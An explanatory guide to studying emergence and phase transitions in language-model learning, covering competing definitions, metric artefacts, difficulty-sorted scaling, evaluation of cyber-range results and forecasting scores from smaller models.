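# How to study emergence and phase transitions in neural network learning

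## What it means to say that an ability emerged

In machine learning, emergence is the appearance of an ability that was absent in smaller or less trained neural networks. The idea comes from the study of complex systems. In a 1972 essay, "More Is Different", the physicist Philip Anderson argued that large collections of simple parts have properties that nobody could predict by extrapolating from a few of the parts. The word took hold in AI research half a century later, after researchers collected dozens of cases in which language models did no better than guessing below a certain size and much better above it.

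Researchers now use "emergence" in several incompatible ways, and many of them call the same events "phase transitions", a term with a stricter meaning in physics. A more neutral word is *jump*, which here means a large change in a measured score over a small change in model size, data or training time, whatever the cause.

### How a language model learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training starts with random weights. At each step, the training program runs the network on a batch of examples and computes the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs were. It then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. This procedure is called gradient descent.

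For a language model, the examples are text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The pretraining loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−2.2, or about 11%, for the right token, and a loss of 1.9 to about 15%.

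The *seed* is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seeds end with different weights and sometimes different abilities. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved during training. Researchers can use a series of checkpoints to test the network as it was at any saved step.

Many tasks can be written as next-token prediction. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022) gives the example of translation, where the user writes "The Swahili translation of 'artificial intelligence' is" and the model continues the sentence. Giving a trained model a task this way, without changing its weights, is called prompting. Most of the disputed abilities appear through prompting, and they surprised people partly because nobody had set out to train them.

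Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each input token and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main components: attention heads, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons, which transform the information at each position separately. At each position, an attention head compares a "query" computed there with a "key" computed at every position available to it. It turns the matches into weights that sum to one and copies information from those positions in proportion to the weights. Heads can also combine into small mechanisms. For example, after the sequence A B C A B, an *induction head* uses the earlier B to predict C, the token that followed it. To do this, it relies on a head in an earlier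 layer that has marked each token with its predecessor.

### Jumps across scale and jumps during training

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) started the debate with plots of score against model scale, in which each point is a separate, finished model. On a test of short arithmetic problems, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models of 70 to 280 billion did much better. On a test of word meanings in context, GPT-3 failed even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that the architecture was the cause, but Google's PaLM later passed at 540 billion parameters without the architectural change they had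 proposed.

These thresholds vary between model families. Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion parameters to do the arithmetic that GPT-3 could do with 13 billion. PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA, both more than twice as large, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better data and architecture as possible reasons.

Induction heads are the standard example of a jump during a single training run. Barez and colleagues report that Olsson and others (2022) tested successive checkpoints and found that these heads formed in a narrow window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text.

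Evidence that an ability jumps during training is not evidence that it jumps with model size, or vice versa. Suppose models of every size learn a skill abruptly at 5 billion tokens, and all of them train on 300 billion. All the finished models have the skill, so a plot of the skill against model size is flat, even though each training run contained a jump. Now suppose a skill requires a certain number of layers, and any network deep enough learns it gradually. The plot against size then shows a jump, even though no individual run contained one.

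An early checkpoint also can't simply stand in for a model trained on less data. Developers usually shrink the gradient steps during a run, so a checkpoint from the middle lacks the small final steps that a shorter, completed run would have included. The substitution is reasonable in special conditions. For example, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, treat training time as equivalent to the amount of data because they keep the step size constant and draw fresh examples at every step.

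### Three definitions and one table

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. In practice, this means that smaller models score near random guessing and larger models score well above it. They add that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. The definition is permissive because it doesn't specify how steeply scores must rise with model size, so an ability counts as emergent as soon as one large model passes a test that every small model fails. Wei and colleagues also suggested that all-or-nothing scoring might produce some of the jumps, and this possibility later became the centre of the dispute.

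Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, replace size with pretraining loss. An ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it:

score above chance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

Here L is the pretraining loss, η is the threshold, and f rises as L falls. The definition uses loss because size alone is a poor guide to how much a model has learned: a small model trained on a lot of text can beat a large one trained on little. Du and colleagues trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same data and tested their checkpoints. Scores from all three lay on the same curves when plotted against loss. On MMLU, a Chinese exam, and a set of maths word problems in English and Chinese, the scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

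This definition can reproduce the older one. With the amount of data fixed, loss falls with the number of parameters N roughly as L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model is, and N₀ and α are fitted constants. Setting L equal to η gives a threshold in size, N = N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α). But the definition describes a bend in the curve, not necessarily a jump, and the scores climbed gradually past 2.2. The evidence for the bend comes from checkpoints of the three long runs. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models to completion, on up to 500 billion tokens, and those stayed close to chance on all four tests. Loss also depends on the text and the tokenizer, so a threshold of 2.2 in one family of models can't be applied to another.

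Lubana and colleagues ask for more than a threshold. Their definition has three conditions:

- performance improves discontinuously on a task that needs the ability;
- several tasks improve in this way at the same time;
- at that point the model learns some regularity in the data, and the improvement tracks the learning of it.

Lubana and colleagues tested the definition on an artificial language with its own grammar and rules about which words go together (a man can walk, a telephone cannot). At around 1,000 training steps, their model went from almost never to almost always matching subjects, verbs and objects correctly. Shortly afterwards, it suddenly improved at unscrambling sentences and at building sentences from given words. The third condition is easy to check here because the experimenters wrote the rules. For a large model trained for general use, researchers first have to guess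 what the regularity is, and the definition deliberately leaves the term "regularity" informal.

An invented set of results shows how far the definitions can diverge. The five models share an architecture, a corpus and a tokenizer. Guessing gives 25% on the exam, which has 1,000 questions with four options each, and about 0% on the unscrambling task.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Pretraining loss | Exam | Unscrambling |
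|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 billion | 300 billion | 2.45 | 25% | 2% |
| B | 3 billion | 300 billion | 2.30 | 26% | 3% |
| C | 10 billion | 300 billion | 2.15 | 41% | 4% |
| D | 30 billion | 300 billion | 2.05 | 52% | 5% |
| E | 3 billion | 3 trillion | 2.14 | 42% | 4% |

With 1,000 questions, the standard error at chance is about 1.4 points, so B's 26% is indistinguishable from guessing, but C's 41% is clearly better. Based on models A to D, exam-taking is emergent in the sense of Wei and colleagues, with a threshold between 3 and 10 billion parameters. But model E also passes, with only 3 billion parameters. It used about three times as much training compute as C, so exam-taking counts as emergent only if "larger" means more training compute rather than more parameters.

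The ability is clearly emergent by Du and colleagues' definition. Every model with a loss of 2.15 or less has it, and the two models with higher losses do not. C and E differ in size but have almost the same loss and almost the same score.

We cannot reach such a verdict using Lubana and colleagues' definition. Five points cannot show a discontinuity, the unscrambling score rises gradually, and the table does not measure what regularity the models learned. A second task whose score jumped alongside the exam score would help, but we still could not tell whether the third condition was met.

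Some researchers propose an even stricter standard. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, argue that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in Anderson's sense. Following Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, they look for a compact internal mechanism that explains the behaviour without reference to the individual weights. By their account, most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued had not been tested against this standard. The standard seems right as a goal for explanation, but almost nobody could use it to call an ability emergent on the day a new model is released.

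### The vocabulary of phase transitions

Heating an open pan of water illustrates the terms researchers borrow from physics. Temperature is the *control parameter*, the quantity someone varies. Density can serve as the *order parameter*, a number that is near zero on one side of a transition (steam) and clearly above zero on the other (liquid). At 100 °C the density drops about 1,600-fold without passing through intermediate values, and liquid and steam can coexist. A transition in which the order parameter jumps like this is called a *first-order transition*.

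If the right amount of water is heated in a strong sealed vessel, the liquid expands while the vapour above it grows denser. The difference between the two densities, which is the order parameter here, shrinks continuously and reaches zero at 374 °C, where the surface of the liquid disappears. The curve has a singular point there, because the difference is positive below 374 °C and exactly zero above it. This is a *second-order transition*. The pressure at that point is about 218 atmospheres. If water is heated at a constant pressure somewhat higher than this, its density falls from liquid-like to gas-like over a narrow range of temperatures, steeply but smoothly. This is a *crossover*, and it stays smooth however much water there is.

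*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) applies this vocabulary to a single attention head that learns to copy the previous token. The control parameter is the number of training examples. The order parameters measure how strongly the head attends to the previous token and how strongly it attends to all tokens equally. With standard attention, the strength of copying jumps at around 300 examples, which is a first-order transition. With linear attention, a simplified variant in which the weights need not sum to one, the head starts to attend to all tokens equally through a second-order transition, then shifts towards copying in a crossover. Fluctuations in the order parameter grow before a second-order transition and can serve as a warning, but there may be no warning in the order parameter before a first-order transition.

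We cannot distinguish these cases from a steep curve measured at a single network size, because finite systems generally change smoothly. In the theory that Lavie and colleagues use, the probability of finding the system in state m is proportional to exp(−Λs(m)), where Λ grows with the size of the system. Suppose that two competing states are alike except that s is lower by Δ in the second. The probability of finding the system in the second state is then 1/(1 + exp(−ΛΔ)), which is a smooth S-shaped curve. At Λ = 10, the probability rises from 12% to 88% as Δ goes from −0.2 to 0.2. At Λ = 1,000, it rises by the same amount between −0.002 and 0.002, and it becomes a vertical step only as Λ goes to infinity. A crossover could match the curve at Λ = 10 exactly but never become a step at any size.

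For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reserves the term "phase transition" for changes that sharpen as width, data or compute grows. It also recommends using an order parameter other than the score being explained, since a change in test accuracy alone may be a property of the benchmark. Many papers use the term more loosely. Wei and colleagues apply it to any dramatic change that would not have been expected from smaller models, and Barez and colleagues apply it to qualitative shifts in general, whether or not they are discontinuous. Readers should check whether a paper compares results across sizes before assuming that it uses the term in the strict sense.

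### Three approaches and the access they need

One approach is to test production models directly. Anyone who can send *queries* can score the replies and show that one model passes a test which another fails. Scores seldom explain why, because models from different developers or years differ in many ways at once and their makers may not publish the size, data or loss. With *open weights*, a researcher can also ablate an attention head (remove it and see what the model can no longer do) or copy internal values from one run into another. But checkpoints from earlier in training may still be missing. Du and colleagues found that Meta's LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters strayed from the common curve early in training, but they had no checkpoints to help them find out why. *Freedom to retrain* is the fullest access, because a researcher can change the data or the procedure and observe the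 effect. Few can afford this at the scale of production models. Wei and colleagues write that cost ruled out testing each difference between PaLM and the earlier models it outperformed.

In a synthetic task, the experimenter controls the rule and the data completely, and can train small networks as often as necessary. When Lubana and colleagues increased the number of descriptive properties in their artificial language, the model took longer to learn which descriptions suit which nouns, but its learning of subjects, verbs and objects hardly changed. Such causal evidence is very hard to get from a production model. The weakness of this method is that its results may not carry over to natural language, because nobody knows the full list of rules there.

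The remaining approach is to study a solvable model, in which the network and the task are simple enough to describe the learning mathematically. This requires no access to anyone's weights, only the ability to train small networks to check the theory. Lavie and colleagues derive how the preferred attention pattern changes with the number of examples, then compare the result with networks trained in the ordinary way. Solvable models are well suited to establishing a phase transition in the strict sense, because a theorist can take the limit of infinite size on paper. The results depend on simplifying assumptions, which for Lavie and colleagues are a single layer, very wide internal representations and random input tokens.

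### Writing down a claim that can fail

"Exam-taking emerges at scale" is too vague for any of these approaches to refute. A testable version names the ability, the measure, the control parameter, the number of runs and at least one rival explanation, along with a result that would favour the rival:

> In *these models*, *this ability*, measured by *this score*, goes from *one level* to *another* as *this control parameter* changes from *one value* to *another*, in *this many* out of *that many* runs. If *this rival explanation* were true instead, *this other measurement* would give *this result*.

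For the invented exam, the claim might read as follows:

> The ability to answer exam questions is measured here by accuracy on 1,000 four-option questions. Among transformers of one design that have finished training on one corpus, accuracy rises from 25% (within 3 points) at a pretraining loss of 2.30 to at least 38% at a loss of 2.15. This holds in all five runs at each loss, each with a different seed. If the weaker models already knew the answers and only failed to match them to the letters A to D, they would also score well above 25% when tested by ranking the written-out answers by probability.

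## Checking whether the metric creates the jump

When a score leaps between one model and the next, the first rival explanation to rule out is that the models improved gradually and the scoring turned their progress into a leap. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that this accounts for many of the abilities that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. Their argument and the replies to it give a procedure with four steps:

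1. Rescore the same outputs with a continuous measure, one that rises a little when the answers get a little better.
2. Enlarge the test until it can distinguish the weaker models' scores from zero, or from guessing.
3. Split the questions by difficulty and plot each group separately.
4. Change the horizontal axis, for example from parameters to pretraining loss.

The steps are ordered roughly from least to most work. Rescoring needs only the saved outputs, or the probabilities the model gave to each answer. The last step may require training new models.

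### Ten tokens, all of them right

Suppose the answers to a task are ten tokens long, and an answer is marked correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*^10.

| Chance that each token is right | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Chance that all ten are right | What a 100-item test would display |
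|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 | 0% in nine tests out of ten |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 | usually between 5% and 17% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 | usually between 50% and 69% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily down the table, while the exact-match score starts near zero, rises slightly, and then reaches a respectable level. The slope of *p*^10 is 10*p*^9, so an extra percentage point of per-token accuracy adds 0.02 points to the exact-match score at *p* = 0.5, 1.3 points at 0.8 and 6.3 points at 0.95.

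Schaeffer and colleagues connect *p* to model size through the loss. The loss on a token is −log *p*, so the chance of getting ten tokens right is e^(−10 × loss). They assume for illustration that the loss shrinks as a power of the number of parameters. In an invented family of models, suppose the loss on the answers is 0.69 at 1 billion parameters and falls by a factor of about 3.2 with every tenfold increase in size. Exact match is then 0.1% at 1 billion parameters, 11% at 10 billion and 50% at 100 billion. On a plot this looks like a threshold just below 10 billion, although the loss falls at the same rate there as at other sizes.

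Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on neighbouring tokens are not really independent, and this can change the exact-match score a lot. Suppose a model gets every token right on half of the questions and 60% of the tokens right on the other half. Its per-token accuracy is 0.8, as in the middle row, but it answers half of the questions perfectly instead of 11%. It therefore helps to compare each model's measured exact-match score with *p*^10, computed from its measured *p*. If the two agree across all the models, the scoring explains the shape of the curve, but if exact match climbs much faster than *p*^10, the scoring explains at most part of it.

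### Rescoring the outputs and enlarging the test

Schaeffer and colleagues tried this on four models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Given two worked examples, the models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Under exact match, accuracy on answers of four or five digits rose abruptly with model size. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to reach the right answer, and found that performance improved smoothly with size.

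Next they kept exact match as the metric and generated more test questions. On the larger test, every model in the family, including the smallest, scored above chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as the *p*^10 argument implies.

A short test can miss this. A score of 0 out of 100 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to 3%. For a ten-token answer, that allows a per-token accuracy as high as 0.70. A tester needs about 3,070 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from the model in the top row of the table. That many sums are easy to generate, but collecting that many professional exam questions or real software bugs is usually impossible, so the tester has to rely on the continuous measure.

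The spacing of the models matters too. The two largest GPT-3 models have 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap, so a plot will show a steep segment there even if performance would have improved gradually across models of intermediate size.

The edit-distance result has a weakness that testers should look for in their own data. A model that adds each column of digits but never carries will get the last digit right every time and the others about half the time, so its edit distance looks decent even though it lacks a step that long addition requires. If it later learns to carry abruptly, its edit distance will improve only modestly. Partial credit is informative only if it rewards part of the ability being tested. Checking this takes little work, since a tester can read a few dozen wrong answers from each model and sort them by type of error.

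Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Over 92% of the abilities that Wei had annotated as emergent there appeared under one of two measures: exact match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives 1 if the right option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tasks used those measures. They ran a more direct test on Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs are available through BIG-Bench. On tasks where LaMDA had jumped under the multiple-choice grade, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer.

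"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also warns that some BIG-Bench results would look like jumps by chance alone, because there are so many combinations of task, measure and model family. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, and the paper counts about 40 measures and 10 model families, which gives roughly 90,000 combinations (the paper says about a million).

In their last experiments, they deliberately produced jumps in image networks, for which they knew of no reports of abrupt new abilities. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the squared error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then scored the networks by the share of photographs rebuilt with an error below a cutoff, and for some cutoffs this score jumped. Transformers that classified handwritten characters improved gradually on single images, but appeared to gain the ability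 suddenly when they had to classify several images correctly in a row to earn a point. A network that read handwritten digits did the same.

The image experiments prove that scoring can produce a jump from smooth progress, but not that it produced any particular jump in a language model. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric", but the paper is more careful. It concludes only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be artefacts, and states that it does not claim language models cannot have such abilities.

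### Measuring progress from the level of guessing

Du and colleagues responded with the same kind of rescoring but got a different result. They scored MMLU and the Chinese exam with two continuous measures, the Brier score and the probability the model gave to the correct option. The threshold remained at a loss of about 2.2.

The Brier score had been improving before the threshold, but this doesn't show that the model was learning answers, because the score on a multiple-choice test also improves when a model just becomes less overconfident. For a question with four options, the score adds up the squared errors over all four, and lower is better. A model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A model that puts 70% on a random option and 10% on each of the others scores 0.12 when that option is right and 1.32 when it is wrong, which averages 1.02. If training only moves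 the second model's probabilities toward 25%, its Brier score falls smoothly from 1.02 to 0.75 without the model learning any answers. In Du and colleagues' checkpoints, the score fell below 0.75 only after the loss had passed the threshold.

Every plot of a continuous measure needs a line for uniform guessing. With *C* options, the Brier score on that line is 1 − 1/*C*. Where the smooth LaMDA curves are above this line, and so worse than uniform guessing, improvement may only reflect less confident predictions.

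Another of Du and colleagues' comparisons is harder to explain by scoring. RACE, a reading test, has multiple-choice questions in much the same format as MMLU, and they scored both by accuracy. Accuracy on RACE improved from the start. If right-or-wrong grading were enough to flatten the beginning of a curve, the RACE curve should have started flat too. They suspect the difference is due to how hard the questions are, but they did not test this.

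Their evidence is narrower than their general conclusion that continuous measures cannot remove the threshold. They rescored the two exams but not the maths word problems, where a model writes out several steps of reasoning and gets a point only if the final number is right. The *p*^10 effect could flatten the early part of the curve on such a task. A model that can produce the right answers but can't match them to the letters A to D will score at chance on the continuous measures too.

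### Questions that move in opposite directions

An average can also stay flat because changes in its parts cancel out. Suppose the probability of the right answer rises from 0.25 to 0.35 on the easier half of a test and falls from 0.25 to 0.15 on the harder half. The average stays at 0.25 even though the models have changed a good deal.

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found a pattern like this in 56 language models. They sorted the 14,042 questions of MMLU into ten groups by difficulty and plotted each group's score against training compute. They scored each question as −(1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability the model gives the correct option, rescaled so that the probabilities of the four options sum to one. The score doesn't depend on how a model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options.

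As compute increased, performance on the easiest questions rose, fell, then rose again and kept rising. Performance on the hardest questions fell, then rose. The two trends roughly offset each other in the smaller models, and average performance began to rise sharply around when the easy questions began their second rise. Wu and Lo found versions of this pattern in six datasets where others had reported emergence, and they use it to forecast the sharp rise from smaller models.

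One of their hard questions shows how a model can get worse by learning something. It asks which way heat doesn't flow under the second law of thermodynamics. The smaller models gave an average probability of only 0.18 to the correct option, "cold to hot without external energy", and 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be a natural choice if the word "doesn't" were missing. A model that has learned some physics but overlooks the negation does worse here than one that guesses. Accuracy on the whole exam wouldn't reveal that the model had learned some physics or that it had missed the negation.

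Wu and Lo also found that rescoring smooths only some jumps. Under their continuous measure, the jump on a set of questions in Persian became a smooth rise, but the jumps on MMLU and on arithmetic remained sharp.

Anyone who repeats the analysis should sort the questions using one set of models and plot the results of another. Wu and Lo defined difficulty by the scores of the models below the threshold. Sorting on those scores separates the groups in those models even if much of the difference is noise, and the gap will tend to shrink in models not used for sorting. This could produce some of the U shape, though the negation example suggests that some of it is real.

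### Changing the horizontal axis

Plotting a score against training compute (roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens) or pretraining loss, instead of parameter count, can change the order of the models. This may remove a jump that appeared only because a well-trained small model was plotted to the left of a poorly trained large one. If the order stays the same, the new axis can make a steep rise look more gradual or even steeper, but scores that were flat at chance will still be flat at chance.

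Du and colleagues suggest measuring every model's loss on one public text and correcting for vocabulary size, so that losses are comparable across corpora and tokenizers. If a developer publishes neither a model's loss nor its size, scores can only be plotted against order of release. The spacing between releases on that axis is arbitrary, so the plot can't show whether a score rose steeply.

The number of tokens a model may use on a task is a useful axis for plotting scores, because the tester always controls it. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised this budget far beyond the usual limits. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores by about 12 percentage points on average. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks whose usual budget is already large,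 nearly doubling the budget added 0.3 points. Newer models usually reached higher scores when the budget was large. Comparing two generations of models at one small budget can therefore understate the gap between them, and comparing them at different budgets can show a gap that doesn't exist. McFadyen and colleagues recommend plotting every model's score over the same wide range of budgets.

They also separate three ways a new model can improve on the previous generation, which helps in interpreting jumps. It may solve tasks that the old one could not (they require success in at least two of five independent attempts), solve the same tasks with fewer tokens, or solve them more consistently. Most of the gains came from new tasks and better consistency. A benchmark that reports a single attempt per task can't distinguish between these two, and only solving new tasks looks like emergence.

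### When only the whole answer counts

For some tasks, a partly correct answer is useless, as when someone enters a ten-digit password with one digit wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric arguably depends on what people want from the model, and people may well want a fully correct answer. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

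It makes sense to keep both scores, because exact match shows a user or a regulator when the ability starts to matter, while the continuous score shows whether anyone could have predicted it.

A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, shows what information is lost without the second score. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into it, while its successors GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs, with a twelfth cut short by an unrelated fault, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12.

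*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) explains that the test has a single goal, which is to recover a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the company's research systems. A run that almost reaches this goal counts the same as one that makes no progress.

To estimate how much this scoring could exaggerate the change, suppose a break-in needs *k* steps, each of which succeeds with probability *q*, so that the solve rate is *q*^*k*. The newer model's 12 successes in 12 runs put its solve rate above 78%, at 95% confidence. If GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, also had 12 attempts, its zero successes would put its rate below 22%. With 32 steps, these limits imply a failure rate per step of at least about 4.6% for the older model and at most about 0.8% for the newer one. The ratio between these limits is five or six for any chain of five or more steps. This is only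 a rough guide, because an agent can retry a failed step. Still, it suggests that the newer models really were several times more reliable, and that the underlying change may have been much less dramatic than a move from never to always.

A different test of two of these models fits that reading. Irregular, a security company working with OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of 226 separate hacking challenges (15%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%). The gain is large, but GPT-5.6 Sol's score was already far from zero.

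### Scoring Zero Energy by steps

AISI has scored an easier network, The Last Ones, by the number of steps completed. The simulated attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI plots the average number of steps completed against the tokens spent. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance rose steadily with the logarithm of the token budget, based on seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack. If AISI had recorded only full completions, the results would have shown no progress across the earlier models and then a sudden success.

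The same method can't be applied directly to Zero Energy, because AISI planted no route through it and there is no fixed list of steps. The milestones would have to apply to any route: control of a first internal machine, an ordinary user's password, administrator rights in one part of the network, and so on up to the research systems. If GPT-5.6 Sol usually reached the second-to-last milestone, the all-or-nothing goal created most of the jump. If it stopped at the same early milestone in every run, it probably lacked something its successors have.

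AISI's observations give some support to the second possibility. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests. But the earlier networks contained deliberate weaknesses, so models had less need for original research.

Time limits can also move a jump. Zorz reports that the median run took 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, GPT-6 Astra would have failed at least six of its 11 runs, while GPT-6.2 Astra would still have succeeded in at least six of its 12. Much of the jump would then have appeared between the two Astra models. Thesis9 notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

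The setup also had a misconfigured router, which let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. They could then reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, as if they already had a foothold. A step score would have to leave out the milestones this made unnecessary. Reading the transcripts could also show which models noticed the shortcut. If only the Astra models did, part of the jump reflects their discovery of this one error. AISI plans to test starts with and without a foothold separately in the next version.

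### What else differs between two production models

Rescoring can show that a jump survives a change of measure. It can't show that scale caused the jump. Several other explanations need checking:

- The newer model may have trained on different data, including more text about the tested skill.
- Developers follow pretraining with further training on instructions, tool use and particular skills, known as post-training. Du and colleagues note that instruction training can raise scores on MMLU and on maths word problems, so a jump may come from this stage with no change in size.
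- A prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. Testers should try several prompts on each model and report all the results.
- Tools and rules for submitting answers change scores too. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions multiplied the score by 1.4 when the model got no feedback, and by 2.0 when it learned whether each answer was right.
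- A refusal looks like a failure. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards to avoid this, and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds that the GPT-6.2 Astra it tested was a pre-release version. The scores therefore don't describe what the public can use.
- A single name can cover several sets of weights. AISI received two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, and it was the newer one that first solved both of the institute's older networks.
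- The developer usually releases one model from one main training run. Small networks that differ only in their seeds sometimes split into a group that has an ability and a group that lacks it, and nobody outside the company can check whether a production model was a lucky draw.

Contamination, the presence of test questions or their solutions in the training data, needs a separate check, usually rebuilding the test from material that appeared after training ended. *GPT-6 Astra*, noze's commentary on that model's published results, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39% on a version built from flaws of the previous three months. The gap is consistent with contamination, but the recent flaws may also be harder. Testing an older model, whose training ended before either set of flaws became public, would help to separate these explanations.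 If it also loses most of its score on the new version, difficulty is the likelier cause.

A comparison of production models can show that one model does a task under stated conditions and another does not. For Zero Energy, it shows that GPT-6.2 Astra, starting from a foothold and with its safeguards off, can break into a small, hardened network with no human defenders in at least 78% of attempts. Network defenders need to know this whether the underlying ability improved gradually or suddenly. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures establish less, because it might succeed with a different prompt or a larger budget.

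To claim that the ability jumps with scale, a researcher would need to test several models of intermediate size at matched budgets and score them by milestones. The models would also need to share the same training data and post-training.

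## Forecasting a jump from smaller models

Predicting a jump from models that still lack the ability is a much harder test of whether researchers understand the jump than fitting a curve to it afterwards. A useful forecast gives the loss, compute or size at which the ability will appear, and roughly how well larger models will do. Developers and regulators would also like to know about a dangerous ability before somebody trains a model that has it.

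### From compute to loss to score

The usual method has two steps. A researcher trains a series of small models and fits their pretraining loss L to their training compute C, with the same kind of power law that the first section used for model size:

L = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

The researcher then fits the task score to the loss, usually with an S-shaped logistic curve:

score = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

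In this formula, b is the score from guessing, a is the height of the rise, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint of the rise, and k sets how steep the rise is. To forecast a larger model's score, the researcher puts its compute into the first formula and the resulting loss into the second. A formula that links task scores to loss or compute is called a downstream scaling law.

When all the small models are below the threshold, the second fit has difficulty separating the height of the rise, a, from its centre, L₀. For losses well above L₀, the curve is close to b + a·e^(kL₀)·e^(−kL), so the data determine only the product a·e^(kL₀). In that range, a large rise centred on a low loss gives nearly the same curve as a small rise centred on a higher one. The table shows two curves for the invented exam from the first section, both with k = 20.

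| Model | Loss | Curve that levels off at 55% | Curve that levels off at 30% | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.45 | 25.1% | 25.1% | 25% |
| B | 2.30 | 26.3% | 26.1% | 26% |
| C | 2.15 | 39.3% | 29.2% | 41% |
| D | 2.05 | 51.1% | 29.9% | 52% |

Someone who has only models A and B can't choose between the curves, because telling them apart at B's loss would take about 140,000 exam questions instead of 1,000. Errors in the loss forecast also grow when the loss is converted to a score. At its steepest, the taller curve rises by 1.5 points for every 0.01 drop in loss, so a loss forecast that is wrong by 0.02 changes the predicted score by 3 points.

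*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) compares this two-step method with a single formula that predicts score directly from compute, −log Q = A/C^α, where Q is accuracy rescaled so that guessing gives zero. The forecasts covered models with up to 6.7 times the compute of the largest model in the fit. The two-step forecasts were off by an average of 6.4% with a logistic curve and 6.7% with a straight line, compared with 2.0% for the single formula. On ARC-Challenge, a science exam, the logistic two-step method fitted the smaller models better than a more flexible one-step curve did but extrapolated worse, so a close fit to small models is weak evidence that a forecast will be accurate.

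The single formula still doesn't solve the problem of the threshold, because Krajewski and colleagues fitted it only to runs that scored at least five points above guessing. It therefore applies only after the rise has begun. Its average error was also larger, at 4.7%, across twelve benchmarks that included maths word problems and programming.

### Two findings that seem to conflict

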